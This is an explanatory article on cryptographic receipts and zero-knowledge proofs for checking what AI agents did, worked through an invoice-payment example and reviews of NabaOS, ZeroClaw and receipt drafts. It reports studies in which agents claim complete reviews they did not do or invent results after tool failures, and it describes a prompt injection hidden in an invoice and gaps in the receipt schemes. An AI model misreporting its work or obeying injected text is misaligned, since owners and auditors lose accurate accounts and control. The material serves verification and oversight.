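# Signed receipts and zero-knowledge proofs for verifying what AI agents did

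## What about an agent's action needs checking, and with what tools?

An AI agent is a language model coupled to software that turns the model's output into actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or moving money. The agent usually also writes the account of what it did, and people act on that account. Cryptography offers two kinds of evidence for checking it. A receipt is a record of one action (the tool, the inputs, the output and the time) that some party has protected with a key. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true, such as that a computation followed a given program, without revealing anything else. The two mostly resolve different doubts, as a small example will show.

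### The invoice

A small company tells its agent to check a supplier's invoice and pay it through the bank's API, the interface programs use to send the bank instructions. The agent then reports, "I checked the invoice and paid 240 euros."

The company is the owner, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. It rents the agent from an operator, a firm that runs the agent on its own servers. Those servers run a model, which only turns text into text, and a runtime, which is ordinary software that reads the model's output and makes any tool calls it requests. The bank is the service. An outsider is anyone else who may later care whether the payment happened, such as the supplier, an auditor or a court. The owner has set a standing rule to pay only suppliers on an approved list and never more than 500 euros on one invoice.

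The runtime first passes the owner's instruction to the model. The model outputs a request to open the invoice, and the runtime opens the file and feeds the text back. The model then outputs a request to pay 240 euros to the account on the invoice, and the runtime sends it to the bank. The bank answers "accepted", the runtime feeds that answer back, and the model writes its report. The model never contacts the bank directly. It receives the bank's answer only as text supplied by the runtime, and the owner sees only the text that the operator passes on.

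### What the report claims, and who could falsify it

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) analyzes a similar report, in which an agent says it found three emails from Alice about a deadline. The agent is claiming that it called the email API, that the API returned three results, and that the emails were about the deadline. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. The invoice report contains the same kinds of claims, plus a few more because money moved and the owner is paying for a particular model.

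| Claim | How it could be false | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| The call was made | No payment request ever left the runtime | The model, by inventing the call; the operator, by forging a log entry |
| The bank returned this result | The bank refused, and the log shows "accepted" | The operator, by editing the log; the bank, by answering falsely |
| The report matches the result | The bank accepted 420 euros and the report gives 240 | The model; the operator, by rewriting the report on its way to the owner |
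| The advertised model made the decision | A cheaper model chose the payment | The operator, or the company that supplies it with the model |
| The payment obeyed the owner's rule | The payee was never on the approved list | The model, by breaking the rule; the operator, by altering the list afterwards |
| The agent did nothing else | A second payment went out | The operator, by leaving a call out of the log; the model, by not mentioning it |

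An outsider who checks an agent's actions also has to consider whether the agent's owner falsified the record. For example, a company that wants its money back has a reason to produce a record showing that the agent paid the wrong account.

Models do misreport their work, even when nobody pushes them to. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models long but feasible file-review jobs, then compared each final report with the agent's own tool calls. Even under a lenient standard, which counted a file as touched on the basis of a single distinctive line, the agent missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. Among those incomplete runs, 52.8 percent of the reports claimed a full review and another 27.5 percent did not mention the gap. A language model sorted the reports into these groups, so this split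 is a little less certain than the count of missed files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review overlooked planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. "I checked the invoice" is the same kind of claim. A record can show that the runtime opened the file and passed its text to the model, but a tool log may hold nothing about whether the model then compared the amount with the order.

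Users also report agents misrepresenting what they did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of delegation failures that draws on users' own accounts, classifies 679 cases, or 10.3 percent, as misrepresentation of the actions the agent performed. These complaints show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary use.

Payment calls can fail without a clear error, and agents may then make up a result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases after a tool failure, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response flagged the failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) similarly traces the problem mainly to agents that accept damaged data when they first receive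 it. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for those that retried once or not at all. Clear error messages help, but permission and login errors still led to fabrication in 11 to 15 percent of cases in that study. If a bank API returns a success code with an empty body, an agent may therefore write "paid 240 euros" without confirmation. A receipt would preserve the empty response but not prevent the unsupported claim, so someone would still have to compare the receipt with the agent's report.

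All this assumes an honest operator with an unreliable model. Smyth and colleagues could catch false reports because they ran the agents and kept the transcripts themselves, but the company in the example sees only the log that the operator hands over. Figuera's main objection to current monitoring products, in *Notarized Agents* (2026), is that the party that acts also writes the log, so a compromised agent or an operator with something to hide can omit, alter or invent entries. This objection rests on access and motive, so it holds even if operators rarely cheat. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of agent records, that a trace is only as trustworthy as the party holding it. The descriptions of the logging systems they reviewed mention no signing or other protection against later edits.

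Basu thinks users of a personal assistant rarely worry about model substitution. That seems right when the assistant runs on the user's own laptop, but less so for a rented agent, because the operator saves money whenever it sends a decision to a cheaper model.

The last claim in the table is awkward to check because true records can give a false impression. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes the same problem in research, where an author runs an experiment many times and submits an accurate, signed record of only the best run. An operator could likewise produce a genuine receipt for 240 euros and withhold the one for the second payment.

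### The building blocks

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. "Pay 240 euros" and "pay 2400 euros" give unrelated hashes, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify data like a fingerprint, and receipts usually hold hashes of the inputs and outputs instead of the data itself. But a hash does not reliably hide its input. Anyone who knows that the input was a whole number of euros below 500 can hash every candidate until one matches.

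A hash chain links records in order. Let H be the hash function, ‖ the joining of two strings, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ the records "opened invoice", "sent payment" and "bank accepted". Then h₁ = H(r₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂) and h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃). A change to r₁ changes every later value, so an owner who saved h₃ at the time will notice the edit. If nobody outside the operator kept h₃, the operator can rebuild the chain from the altered record on.

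A Merkle tree lets a checker confirm that a record belongs to a large collection without seeing the other records. With four records, the operator hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs, and hashes the two pair-values into a single root. To show that the second record is in the collection, the operator provides that record, the hash of the first record and the pair-value of the other two. The checker recomputes the root from these and compares it with the original. The number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the collection's size, so about 20 are enough for a million records. Merkle trees are used in transparency logs, which are public, append-only logs whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed.

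None of these involves a key, so anyone can compute them, including a forger. A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret. Krawczyk (1997), in *HMAC*, describes the typical setting as two parties who share a secret key and want to validate what passes between them. HMAC, which he designed with Mihir Bellare and Ran Canetti, computes a tag T from a message M by hashing twice with the key mixed in each time. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft standard from the US standards agency NIST, give it as

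T = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M)),

where K₀ is the secret key fitted to the hash function's block size, opad and ipad are two fixed patterns, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. To check a tag, the receiver computes it afresh and compares. That is also the weakness. Suppose the operator and the owner share a key, and the operator tags "paid 240 euros". The owner can be confident that the operator wrote it, since nobody else has the key. An auditor cannot, even if the owner hands over the key, because the owner could have made the same tag alone. The draft standard puts it in one line: the assurance is not transferable to third parties. Cryptographers call the owner here a designated verifier, the one party whom the evidence can convince, because that party could have produced it.

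A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps and uses to sign, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes and which can only check signatures. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) states that anyone can verify a signature and that the recipient can use it as evidence before a third party. If the bank signs "accepted 240 euros, account ending 17", the auditor needs only the bank's public key and some reason to believe that it is the bank's. The signature ties the statement to whoever holds the private key, but does not show that the statement is true.

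A commitment fixes data now so that it can be revealed later, or never. The simplest version hashes the data together with a long random number. The company could publish this hash for its approved-supplier list on Monday. On Friday it can give the list and the random number to an auditor, who recomputes the hash to confirm that the list hasn't changed. The random number prevents outsiders from discovering the list by hashing guesses until one matches, as they could with a bare hash.

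Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s as an exchange between a prover and a verifier. A standard toy case has a colour-blind verifier and two balls, one red and one green, otherwise identical. The prover claims that the colours differ. The verifier hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped. *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* lists three requirements for such a protocol, and the game meets all of them:

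- Completeness: if the statement is true, the prover can convince the verifier. With balls of different colours, she answers correctly every time.
- Soundness: if it is false, she cannot, except by luck. With identical balls she must guess, and the chance of surviving 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing else. He already knew whether he had swapped, and he still has no idea which ball is red.

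For an invoice, the operator could prove the statement "the amount inside this commitment is at most 500 euros" without disclosing the amount.

A film of the ball game would not convince anyone else, because the two players could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. Non-interactive proofs remove this limit. In the usual method, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the prover derives the challenges from a hash of her own messages, so no verifier has to choose them at random and anyone can check the finished proof later. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) has a chapter on these publicly verifiable arguments.

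A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a proof of this kind that is also short. If a program adds up a million payments, a SNARK can show that the total is right in far less space than the payments take up. Definitions differ slightly, as the one in the documentation of Zcash, a cryptocurrency project, requires only that the proof's length grow very slowly with the size of the computation, while Nitulescu, in *zk-SNARKs*, also expects checking to take much less work than it would by conventional means. "Argument" means that soundness holds against provers with realistic computing power. Zero knowledge is optional, and people who want a SNARK only to avoid redoing a computation may not need it.

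### Who can check, and what the check establishes

These tools differ in whether anyone can check the evidence (public verifiability) or only someone with a particular secret. They also differ in whether a successful check establishes that some party vouches for a record or that a computation was correct.

| | Only a particular party can check | Anyone can check |
|---|---|---|
| A party vouches for a record | MAC on "paid 240 euros" | Bank's signature on "accepted 240 euros" |
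| A computation was correct | Interactive proof, like the ball game | Non-interactive proof, such as a publicly verifiable SNARK |

A position on one line does not determine the position on the other, so the lecture slides *Zero Knowledge Succinct Arguments* list "publicly verifiable" as a property separate from zero knowledge and succinctness.

The second line matters more for what the owner learns about the payment. The bank's signature is evidence that the bank accepted 240 euros, but it doesn't show which model chose to pay. Systems such as zkAgent aim to prove facts about the model's computation. Such a proof can establish that the named model produced a given payment request from a given input, but it would still pass if the operator had given the model a forged answer from the bank. Basu similarly notes that a model can compute a hallucination correctly. His table comparing receipts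 with zero-knowledge proofs covers speed, hardware and whether each method catches hallucinations, but not who is able to check.

That omission is easy to miss because the literature uses "signed receipt" for both kinds of key. In Basu's system, NabaOS, the receipt's "signature" field contains an HMAC tag. Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, describes a record with nearly identical fields (an identifier, the tool, hashes of the arguments and the result, a time) but signs it with an RSA private key, so anyone with the public key can check it. Figuera surveys several projects that sign with Ed25519, another public-key scheme, but also calls Basu's receipts "HMAC-signed". Below, a MAC receipt is one whose checker needs the secret key and could therefore have forged it, and a signature receipt is one that anyone can check with a public key. Some specifications rule out a bare HMAC.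 *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), for example, requires Ed25519, ECDSA or RSA signatures on every receipt, with public keys available for offline checking.

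## How does a receipt that only a key holder can check work?

NabaOS, the agent runtime that Basu describes, uses MAC receipts to catch a model that misreports its own work. The runtime both makes and checks the receipts, so the secret key never has to leave it. Only the model is untrusted. It can report a payment that the runtime did not send, but it cannot make a valid receipt for that payment because it has no access to the key.

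### From the payment to the verdict

Applied to the invoice, NabaOS works roughly like this:

1. The model requests a payment of 240 euros, and the runtime sends the request to the bank.
2. The runtime hashes the request and the bank's answer, copies a few important values out of the answer, adds an HMAC-SHA256 tag and stores the result as a receipt.
3. The runtime passes the bank's answer to the model, which writes its report and labels each claim with the kind of source it came from.
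4. A checking program looks for the receipts behind each claim and compares them with what the model wrote.
5. The program gives the report a trust level, from "fully verified" down to "unreliable", with a separate level for plain opinion.
6. The runtime delivers the report, adds a warning or blocks it, according to rules that the operator set beforehand. A trading bot might block every report with an unresolved contradiction, while a general assistant might only warn.

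The labels in step 3 come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which sorts knowledge by how a person came to have it. A claim can rest on direct tool output, inference, outside testimony or the absence of something, or it can be an ungrounded opinion. "The bank accepted 240 euros" rests on tool output. "The supplier will probably have the money tomorrow" is an inference, and the checker should accept it as an inference rather than mark it false.

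Besides the identifier, tool name, two hashes, time and tag, the receipt contains the number of items the tool returned (result_count) and a list of facts taken from the output. According to the NabaOS manual, whoever writes a plug-in declares in advance which facts to copy, such as temperature and wind speed for a weather plug-in. A bank plug-in would need to declare the amount and preferably the payee's account.

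The tag is T = HMAC-SHA256(K, m), where K is the runtime's secret key and m is a string made from the receipt's fields. HMAC hashes twice because a single hash of the key followed by the message, H(K ‖ m), would let a forger extend the message. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, carries a running state from each block to the next, and outputs the final state. Anyone who saw H(K ‖ m) could continue hashing from that state and, without knowing K, produce a valid tag for m followed by some padding and any text they chose. HMAC's outer hash prevents this by hiding the inner state. The two fixed patterns in the formula (the byte 36 repeated for the inner hash and 5c for the outer one, in hexadecimal) make the two hashes start from different values. As far as anyone knows, a forger without the key can do little better than guess a 256-bit number.

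### Two false reports

Suppose the model never requests a payment but still writes "paid 240 euros". The store holds a receipt for opening the invoice but none for a payment. If the model cites a made-up receipt identifier, the checker finds no receipt with that identifier. If the model makes up a whole receipt, including a tag, the runtime recomputes the tag from the other fields and gets a different value.

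Suppose the model requests 420 euros by mistake, the bank accepts, and the model reports 240. The receipt is genuine this time. The checker finds 240 in the report and 420 among the facts, and flags the contradiction. It can do this only because the plug-in copied the amount into the facts, since it can't compare the sentence "paid 240 euros" with a hash of the bank's answer.

In both cases, it is mainly the lookup that catches the error. If the model cannot write to the receipt store, a log without cryptography would expose the same two errors. The tag becomes useful when receipts pass through a place where the model or another program can write, such as the conversation itself or a shared database.

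### How well it does on Basu's benchmark

Basu tested the system on NyayaVerifyBench, a set of 1,800 synthetic scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. He planted six kinds of error in equal numbers and included scenarios without planted errors as controls. Three annotators marked which claims were factual and which receipts supported them, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect). He translated only the user's request and the model's report, because the tool output is structured data that stays the same in every language.

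NabaOS caught 91 percent of the planted errors, raised false alarms on 4 percent of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu compared it with five baselines, including one with no checking. Asking the model twice and flagging differences caught 45 percent and took three to five seconds. Comparing the report with the tool's output by similarity of meaning caught 52 percent, with false alarms on 18 percent of clean scenarios. Simple pattern-matching rules caught 35 percent. The best baseline, a small classifier in the style of an earlier method called SVIP, caught 68 percent, with 10 percent false alarms.

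| Planted error | What it might look like in the invoice task | NabaOS | SVIP-style classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | "I paid", with no payment request | 94.2% | 65% |
| False absence | "No earlier invoices", when the search returned three | 91.3% | 60% |
| Wrong fact | 240 euros for 420 | 89.1% | 68% |
| Wrong count | "Two invoices are due", when the tool returned five | 87.6% | 71% |
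| Inference stated as fact | "The supplier has the money", from a bank answer that says only "accepted" | 82.3% | 72% |
| Invented source | A web page that the agent never opened | 78.4% | 58% |

The two weakest rates have different causes. To recognize an inference stated as fact, the checker relies partly on the model's own labels. Claude models followed the labelling instructions 92 percent of the time and open models 85 percent. The checker treats unlabelled claims as ungrounded, which is cautious but loses information. A model that labelled all its guesses as tool output could pass this check. To detect invented sources, the checker has to fetch the web page again. Basu says such cross-checking adds 200 to 500 milliseconds, and the fetch can fail because the site has changed or blocks the request.

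Detection varied little by language, from 88.7 percent in Chinese to 92.8 percent in English. That is a spread of 4.1 points, compared with 17.3 for the SVIP-style classifier. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands, and the checker sometimes misreads them when it compares them with the digits in a receipt. Basu attributes the lower Chinese figure to these errors.

Claims at the "fully verified" level were correct 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 94.2 percent for "mostly verified", 82.5 percent for "partial" and 23.4 percent for "unreliable". Basu says most of the errors at the top level came from tools that had returned wrong data, which a receipt records unchanged.

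How useful the alarms are depends on how often agents make such errors. If 100 of 1,000 reports are wrong, then at Basu's rates the checker raises 91 correct alarms and 36 false ones, which seems tolerable. If only 10 are wrong, it raises about 9 correct alarms and 40 false ones, and a user who finds that four in five alarms are false will probably stop reading them.

### Where the paper does not add up

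The tag leaves out the fields that the checker uses most. In Basu's printed formula, m includes neither result_count nor the facts, although he writes that changing the count would break the signature. Suppose the bank accepted 420 euros, and a faulty plug-in with access to the receipt database changes the amount in the facts to 240. The tag still passes, and the model's false "240" now matches the receipt. To detect the change, someone would have to check the bank's full answer against the output hash and extract the amount again, which is possible only if the runtime kept the answer.

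This weakness does not help a model that cannot write to the database, so it does not affect the benchmark results. Adding the two fields to m would easily fix it, and the code may already do so. But anyone who builds a system from the printed formula will get the weaker version.

The headline detection rate is also inconsistent with the table. Basu reports 91 percent across all 1,800 scenarios, but the table's rates for the six error types average 87.2 percent, and he says the six types are equally common. The rates for the four languages average 90.8 percent, which fits the headline. The pattern-matching baseline has a larger gap, with 35 percent overall and an average of 24.5 percent across the error types. NabaOS is well ahead on either set of numbers, so the ranking doesn't change, but its exact detection rate is less certain.

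It is also odd that NabaOS missed 5.8 percent of the invented tool calls. Basu calls their detection deterministic, since a call either has a receipt or doesn't, and he says it does not depend on the model's labels. The lookup is deterministic, but the checker first has to recognize that a sentence claims an action. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) presents another tool for comparing agents' reports with receipts and notes that simple text patterns miss indirect phrasing. For example, "The supplier is all settled" claims a payment without using the word "pay". The paper also finds that off-the-shelf language classifiers tend to treat a claim with no receipts behind it as neutral, when it should count as a warning. NabaOS probably missed most of the 5.8 percent before the lookup, while identifying claims in the text.

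The abstract lists zkLLM, a zero-knowledge proof system for language models, and three other ways of verifying AI computation among the approaches compared, but the table of benchmark results includes none of the four. Basu's argument that receipts need far fewer computing resources than proofs is therefore not based on running both on the same scenarios.

### What exists beyond the paper

Basu says he has released the benchmark and a version of the checker written in Rust. The NabaOS manual points to a public code repository and says the runtime generates a receipt for every step it executes in a planned sequence. However, the manual's threat model lists six main dangers, including prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that the agent reads) and leaked passwords, but not invented tool calls. Maxwell writes that NabaOS does not check the model's prose against tool receipts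 at all.

That contradicts the paper. Maxwell is promoting a rival tool and makes the point in passing, so his remark should not settle the matter. One possible explanation is that the public software lacks the checker Basu tested. Apparently nobody has independently rerun the benchmark, so the 91 percent figure is still the designer's measurement of his own system, using errors he planted.

Maxwell's test of his tool gives some idea of how results change with less artificial material. On a fixed set of 250 examples, the tool judged 93.2 percent correctly. He then had two models make live tool calls, some of which succeeded while others failed, crashed or went to the wrong target. Over 60 turns of this, accuracy fell to 76.7 percent. The tool caught 25 of the 26 unsupported reports but wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones, or 38 percent. Sixty turns is a small sample, and the software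 differs from Basu's. Still, a false alarm rate nearly ten times as high is a good reason not to expect one as low as 4 percent in ordinary use.

His tool also records whether a call completed, the called tool reported a failure, the tool server rejected the request before running it, or the call crashed partway through. For a payment, a crash is the worrying outcome because the money may have left even though no confirmation came back. His tool therefore records the call as executed but not successful, and the model is not allowed to claim that it paid.

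Another developer's project, listed on Glama, a directory of software for agents, uses Basu's types of claim but has a separate model split the answer into claims and label them, so the agent no longer labels its own statements. The developer says the tag also covers a snippet of the tool's output, which partly closes the gap in Basu's formula.

### ZeroClaw's short-lived key

ZeroClaw is another agent runtime, and its developers credit Basu's paper for the idea. ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts* gives the formula as

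receipt = HMAC-SHA256(key, tool_name ‖ args ‖ result ‖ timestamp).

The tag covers the whole result, so changing a count or an amount breaks it. However, the formula shows no separators between the fields. If the code joins them directly, someone could move a character from the end of the arguments to the start of the result without changing the tag. Marking where each field ends would prevent this.

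ZeroClaw Labs' *Module tool_receipts* describes receipts as an optional feature that the operator has to enable. When it is enabled, the runtime attaches a receipt to the tool's output and gives both to the model, with an instruction to repeat the receipt in its answer. The tag's purpose is clearer here than in NabaOS, because the receipt appears in text that the model writes. The model can copy a receipt it has seen but cannot make a new one that passes the check.

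The runtime can also print the receipts under the answer. The owner of the invoice would then see a string of letters and digits next to "paid 240 euros" but couldn't check it, because only the runtime has the key. A made-up string would look just as convincing. ZeroClaw Labs says that the runtime detects false receipts, but the list of finished features covers only generating, logging and displaying receipts. It includes no step that compares the claims in the model's final answer with the receipts. ZeroClaw therefore seems to provide the receipts but leave out most of the checking that Basu measured.

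A receipt also doesn't prove that the tool ran, because the runtime issues one for every tool request, including requests that it blocks. A blocked payment therefore has a valid receipt, and the reader must check the result to know whether any money moved. The receipts listed under the answer leave out payments by a sub-agent that keeps working in the background, because the runtime prints the list before the sub-agent finishes.

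The biggest difference from an ordinary audit record is that a receipt can be checked only until the server restarts. ZeroClaw creates a random 256-bit key when its server process starts, keeps it only in memory and replaces it at every restart. If the agent pays the invoice on Monday and the operator restarts the server on Wednesday, nobody, including the operator, can check Monday's receipt on Friday. Keeping the key off the disk has the advantage that a thief can't steal it with the disk, but it also means an auditor can't recover it from there. ZeroClaw Labs plans a permanent database of receipts but has no plans to make them checkable after a restart, so the database would hold old tags that no one could tell apart from random text.

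All conversations in a running process share the same key, and the formula contains nothing to identify the conversation, so a genuine receipt from one customer's conversation would pass in another's. The designers accept this because they want to catch a model inventing things, not to stop forgery between conversations. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different scheme, AttestMCP, which includes a session identifier in the HMAC input and checks the tag before the tool runs.

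### An honest runtime and honest tools

All of these schemes assume that the runtime records results accurately. The runtime executes the call, writes down the result and holds the key, so it could tag "bank accepted 240 euros" without contacting the bank. An operator who controls the runtime could deliberately make it do this. The assumption is reasonable for someone who runs NabaOS on their own machine and wants to know whether the model is making things up. It is much less reasonable for the company in the invoice example, which rents its agent from the operator whose log it wants to check.

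Other programs on the machine must also be unable to read the key. Maxwell warns that if the agent's process holds the key, a compromised plug-in could read it and forge receipts. His tool keeps the key in a separate process and removes it from the environment of the tool servers it starts. Other programs running under the same user account might still be able to read a key file, so he recommends using a separate account or container when the local code is not trustworthy.

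The tools also have to return true answers. If the bank's server answers "accepted" but never moves the money, the runtime will still produce a valid receipt for the false answer. Basu acknowledges that someone who controls a tool's server could get misinformation labelled "fully verified", and he recommends authenticating the tools separately. For a user who does not know how the label works, a false answer with that label may be worse than one with no label.

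A valid tag also doesn't prove that anyone wanted the payment. If the invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to pay a different account, and the model follows that instruction, the request still goes through the normal runtime and receives a normal tag. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* makes this point about AttestMCP, which relies on a table of permissions to limit such calls. In the example, the owner's list of approved suppliers would have to block the payment.

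*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, found that two of the four model vendors it examined use a similar kind of evidence on their own traffic. Anthropic attaches a signature to Claude's reasoning, and its servers check the signature when a customer's software sends the reasoning back. Google does the same for Gemini 3 and also covers tool calls, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing. These signatures let the provider confirm that its own earlier output has come back unaltered, but an outside auditor cannot check them.

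MAC receipts are less suitable for passing on to others. For example, an Internet-Draft, a working proposal that anyone may submit to the internet standards body IETF, describes receipts for decisions to allow or refuse an agent's command. Other systems are meant to use these receipts as evidence, but the first reference implementation tags them with HMAC-SHA256, so any system able to check them could also forge them.

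## How can an outsider check a receipt?

An outsider can check a receipt without relying on the company or the operator only if checking it requires no secret. For example, suppose the company and the operator share an HMAC key so that the company can check the operator's receipts. The invoice was for 240 euros, but the bank statement shows a payment of 420. The company says the agent requested 420 and sues the operator for the difference. The operator says the agent requested 240 and someone at the company raised the amount in the bank's web portal before releasing the payment.

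### Two valid tags in court

The company presents a receipt for a request of 420 euros, and the operator presents one with the same identifier and time for 240. The court's expert can't check either receipt without the key, so one of the parties hands over the key. The expert recomputes both tags and finds both valid. Both parties have the key, so either could have written either receipt, and the tags don't help the court decide between them. The expert and anyone who sees the key in the court file can now write valid receipts too, so the parties have to stop using that key.

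The company is slightly better off if only the operator has the key, as with NabaOS and ZeroClaw. The company cannot have forged a receipt that it saved at the time, so if the operator gives the expert the real key and the receipt passes, the receipt must have come from the operator. But the operator can hand over a random string instead, and the company's receipt will fail. If the operator had published a commitment to the key in advance, the expert would notice the false key, but the operator could still say that the real one was lost when the server restarted.

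### What a public key changes

Ed25519, the signature scheme in several of the formats mentioned so far, uses points on an elliptic curve, and adding two such points gives another. Let B be a fixed point that everyone knows. The signer picks a secret number a as the private key and publishes the point A = aB (B added to itself a times) as the public key. Getting A from a is quick, but nobody knows a feasible way to get a from A. To sign a message M, the signer derives a one-time secret number r and computes

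R = rB, c = H(R ‖ A ‖ M), s = r + ca,

where sums of numbers are modulo a fixed large prime. The signature consists of R and s. The checker computes c in the same way and tests whether sB = R + cA. A genuine signature passes because sB = rB + caB. Every value in the test is public, so the checker gains nothing that would help with a forgery.

Suppose the operator had signed its receipts this way. The expert looks up the operator's public key and checks the company's receipt for 420 euros. If it passes, the company cannot have written it. The operator also cannot easily disown what it signed, a property called non-repudiation. It can still sign a receipt for 240 euros on the morning of the hearing, but then the court has two contradictory statements from the operator. The operator could also have signed false records from the start, so it matters who holds the signing key. The receipt is also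 transferable, meaning that the company can send it to its insurer, and the insurer to its lawyers, and each of them can repeat the check.

### A receipt format in detail

Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, proposes a format for such receipts as an Internet-Draft. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, checks each tool call against a policy and signs a receipt for its decision. For the invoice payment, the receipt could look like this, with the long values shortened:

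```
{
  "payload": {
    "type": "protectmcp:decision",
    "tool_name": "send_payment",
    "decision": "allow",
    "policy_digest": "sha256:5d1e...",
    "previousReceiptHash": "sha256:90ab...",
    "issued_at": "2026-10-05T09:14:02Z",
    "issuer_id": "sb:issuer:7Hq2..."
  },
  "signature": {
    "alg": "EdDSA",
    "kid": "sb:issuer:7Hq2...",
    "sig": "c4f0..."
  }
}
```

The decision can be to allow the call, deny it, limit its rate or hold it for human approval. The policy digest is a hash of the policy files, which here would contain the approved suppliers and the 500-euro limit. If the operator publishes those files, an outsider can recompute the digest and see which rules the gateway claims to have applied.

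A signature covers exact bytes, but software can write the same JSON data with the fields in a different order or with extra spaces. Farley therefore requires canonical JSON, which sorts the fields by name and removes the spaces. The signer converts the payload to this form, signs the resulting bytes and attaches the signature. The checker converts the payload again and tests the signature against the result.

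The rule for which bytes the signature covers has been hard to specify. In the June version of the draft, it differed between sections. Michael Msebenzi found the contradiction by building his own checking program. Developers were using two receipt layouts, each with its own rule, and a checker who applies the wrong rule will reject genuine receipts. The August version describes both.

The receipt names the signer's key, but the checker must get the key itself from somewhere else, such as the operator's authenticated website or a configuration file. Otherwise anyone could generate a key pair, sign a false receipt in the operator's name and enclose the matching public key. Farley calls a signature verified with an enclosed key "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance. He added the rule after a public test of an earlier version exposed the gap.

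The receipts form a hash chain, in which each receipt contains a hash of the whole previous receipt, including its signature. An outsider can therefore tell if receipts are missing from the middle of the chain, but not if they are missing from the end.

An optional extension lets the operator reveal some fields and hide others. Suppose it commits to the amount, customer, invoice number and payee. For each field it computes

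leaf = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ canonical JSON of name, salt and value),

where the salt is a random string of at least 16 bytes. It then combines the leaves in a Merkle tree, using node = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right), and puts only the root in the signed payload. The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off an inner node as a field. To reveal the amount, the operator gives the expert its name, value and salt, plus the hashes needed to recompute the signed root. The other salts stay secret, so the expert can't guess the hidden fields.

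### What the court could still not settle

The example receipt would not settle the dispute because it omits the amount. Farley bans raw tool arguments from the payload to protect privacy. The operator could commit to the amount with the extension, or include a hash of the full payment request. The field for that hash also allows a preview of the first 256 characters, which for a short payment request would probably show everything the ban is meant to keep out. A separate receipt type for spending includes the amount but leaves out the agent's identity.

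An "allow" receipt shows only that the gateway permitted the payment. Farley warns checkers not to read it as evidence that the tool ran, and says a separate receipt should record the result. None of the six receipt types in the draft is specifically for tool-call results, so developers have to design their own.

An operator can also try to disown a genuine signature by claiming that someone stole the signing key. Farley accepts that a theft makes every receipt signed with that key suspect. The signer sets the time in a receipt, so a thief could backdate one. Farley suggests entering receipts in Rekor, a public transparency log, which gives independent evidence that a receipt existed at a certain time. If the 420-euro receipt was in Rekor on Monday and the operator reports a theft on Friday, the operator has to claim that the thief already had the key on Monday. That claim is less convenient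 for the operator, but a court can't rule it out from the signature alone.

### The status of the drafts

Farley's draft is an individual submission, and the IETF's public record lists no working group stream or consensus for it. The first version dates from March 2026 and the fourth, numbered 03, from 29 August. That version expires on 2 March 2027 unless Farley replaces it. He works for ScopeBlind, which also makes the reference software, so the format is closer to one company's proposal than to a standard.

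*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) lists seven other drafts for records of this kind, including Farley's, and adds an eighth. Sahu's receipt records an attempted action and whether it succeeded, which is closer to what the court wants. It has a general field for details of the action, although Sahu recommends filling it with identifiers and hashes instead of the content itself. The receipt also contains the public key, but the checker must compare it with a copy obtained elsewhere.

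The main technical difference is how each receipt links to the previous one. Farley's format hashes the previous receipt's canonical form, while Sahu's hashes its exact bytes as stored. Sahu's method covers everything in the record, including fields the checker doesn't recognize, and any two programs will compute the same hash. But a database that only reorders the fields would break the chain. Both formats use Ed25519, but they arrange the signed data differently, so a program written for one can't check the other.

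### Why one might not want everyone to check

Anyone who obtains a signature receipt can check it, including people the signer never wanted to convince. Suppose a former employee of the company sells its payment receipts to a competitor. If the receipts reveal amounts and payees, the competitor learns what the company pays its suppliers and can be sure the figures come from the operator. If the log were unsigned, the company could claim the employee made it up.

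*Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (Babel and Sedlmeir, 2023) discusses the same problem for digital identity cards. A person who proves something about their health to a clinic may want to be able to deny it to everyone else. Some members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, oppose digital identity wallets partly because they produce personal data that machines can verify. Selective disclosure helps, but anyone who receives a revealed field can still pass it on with its proof.

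The drawback of deniability for agent records is that if the operator can disown a receipt shown to a competitor, it can also disown it in court. That is acceptable if the company worries more about leaks than about a dispute with the operator.
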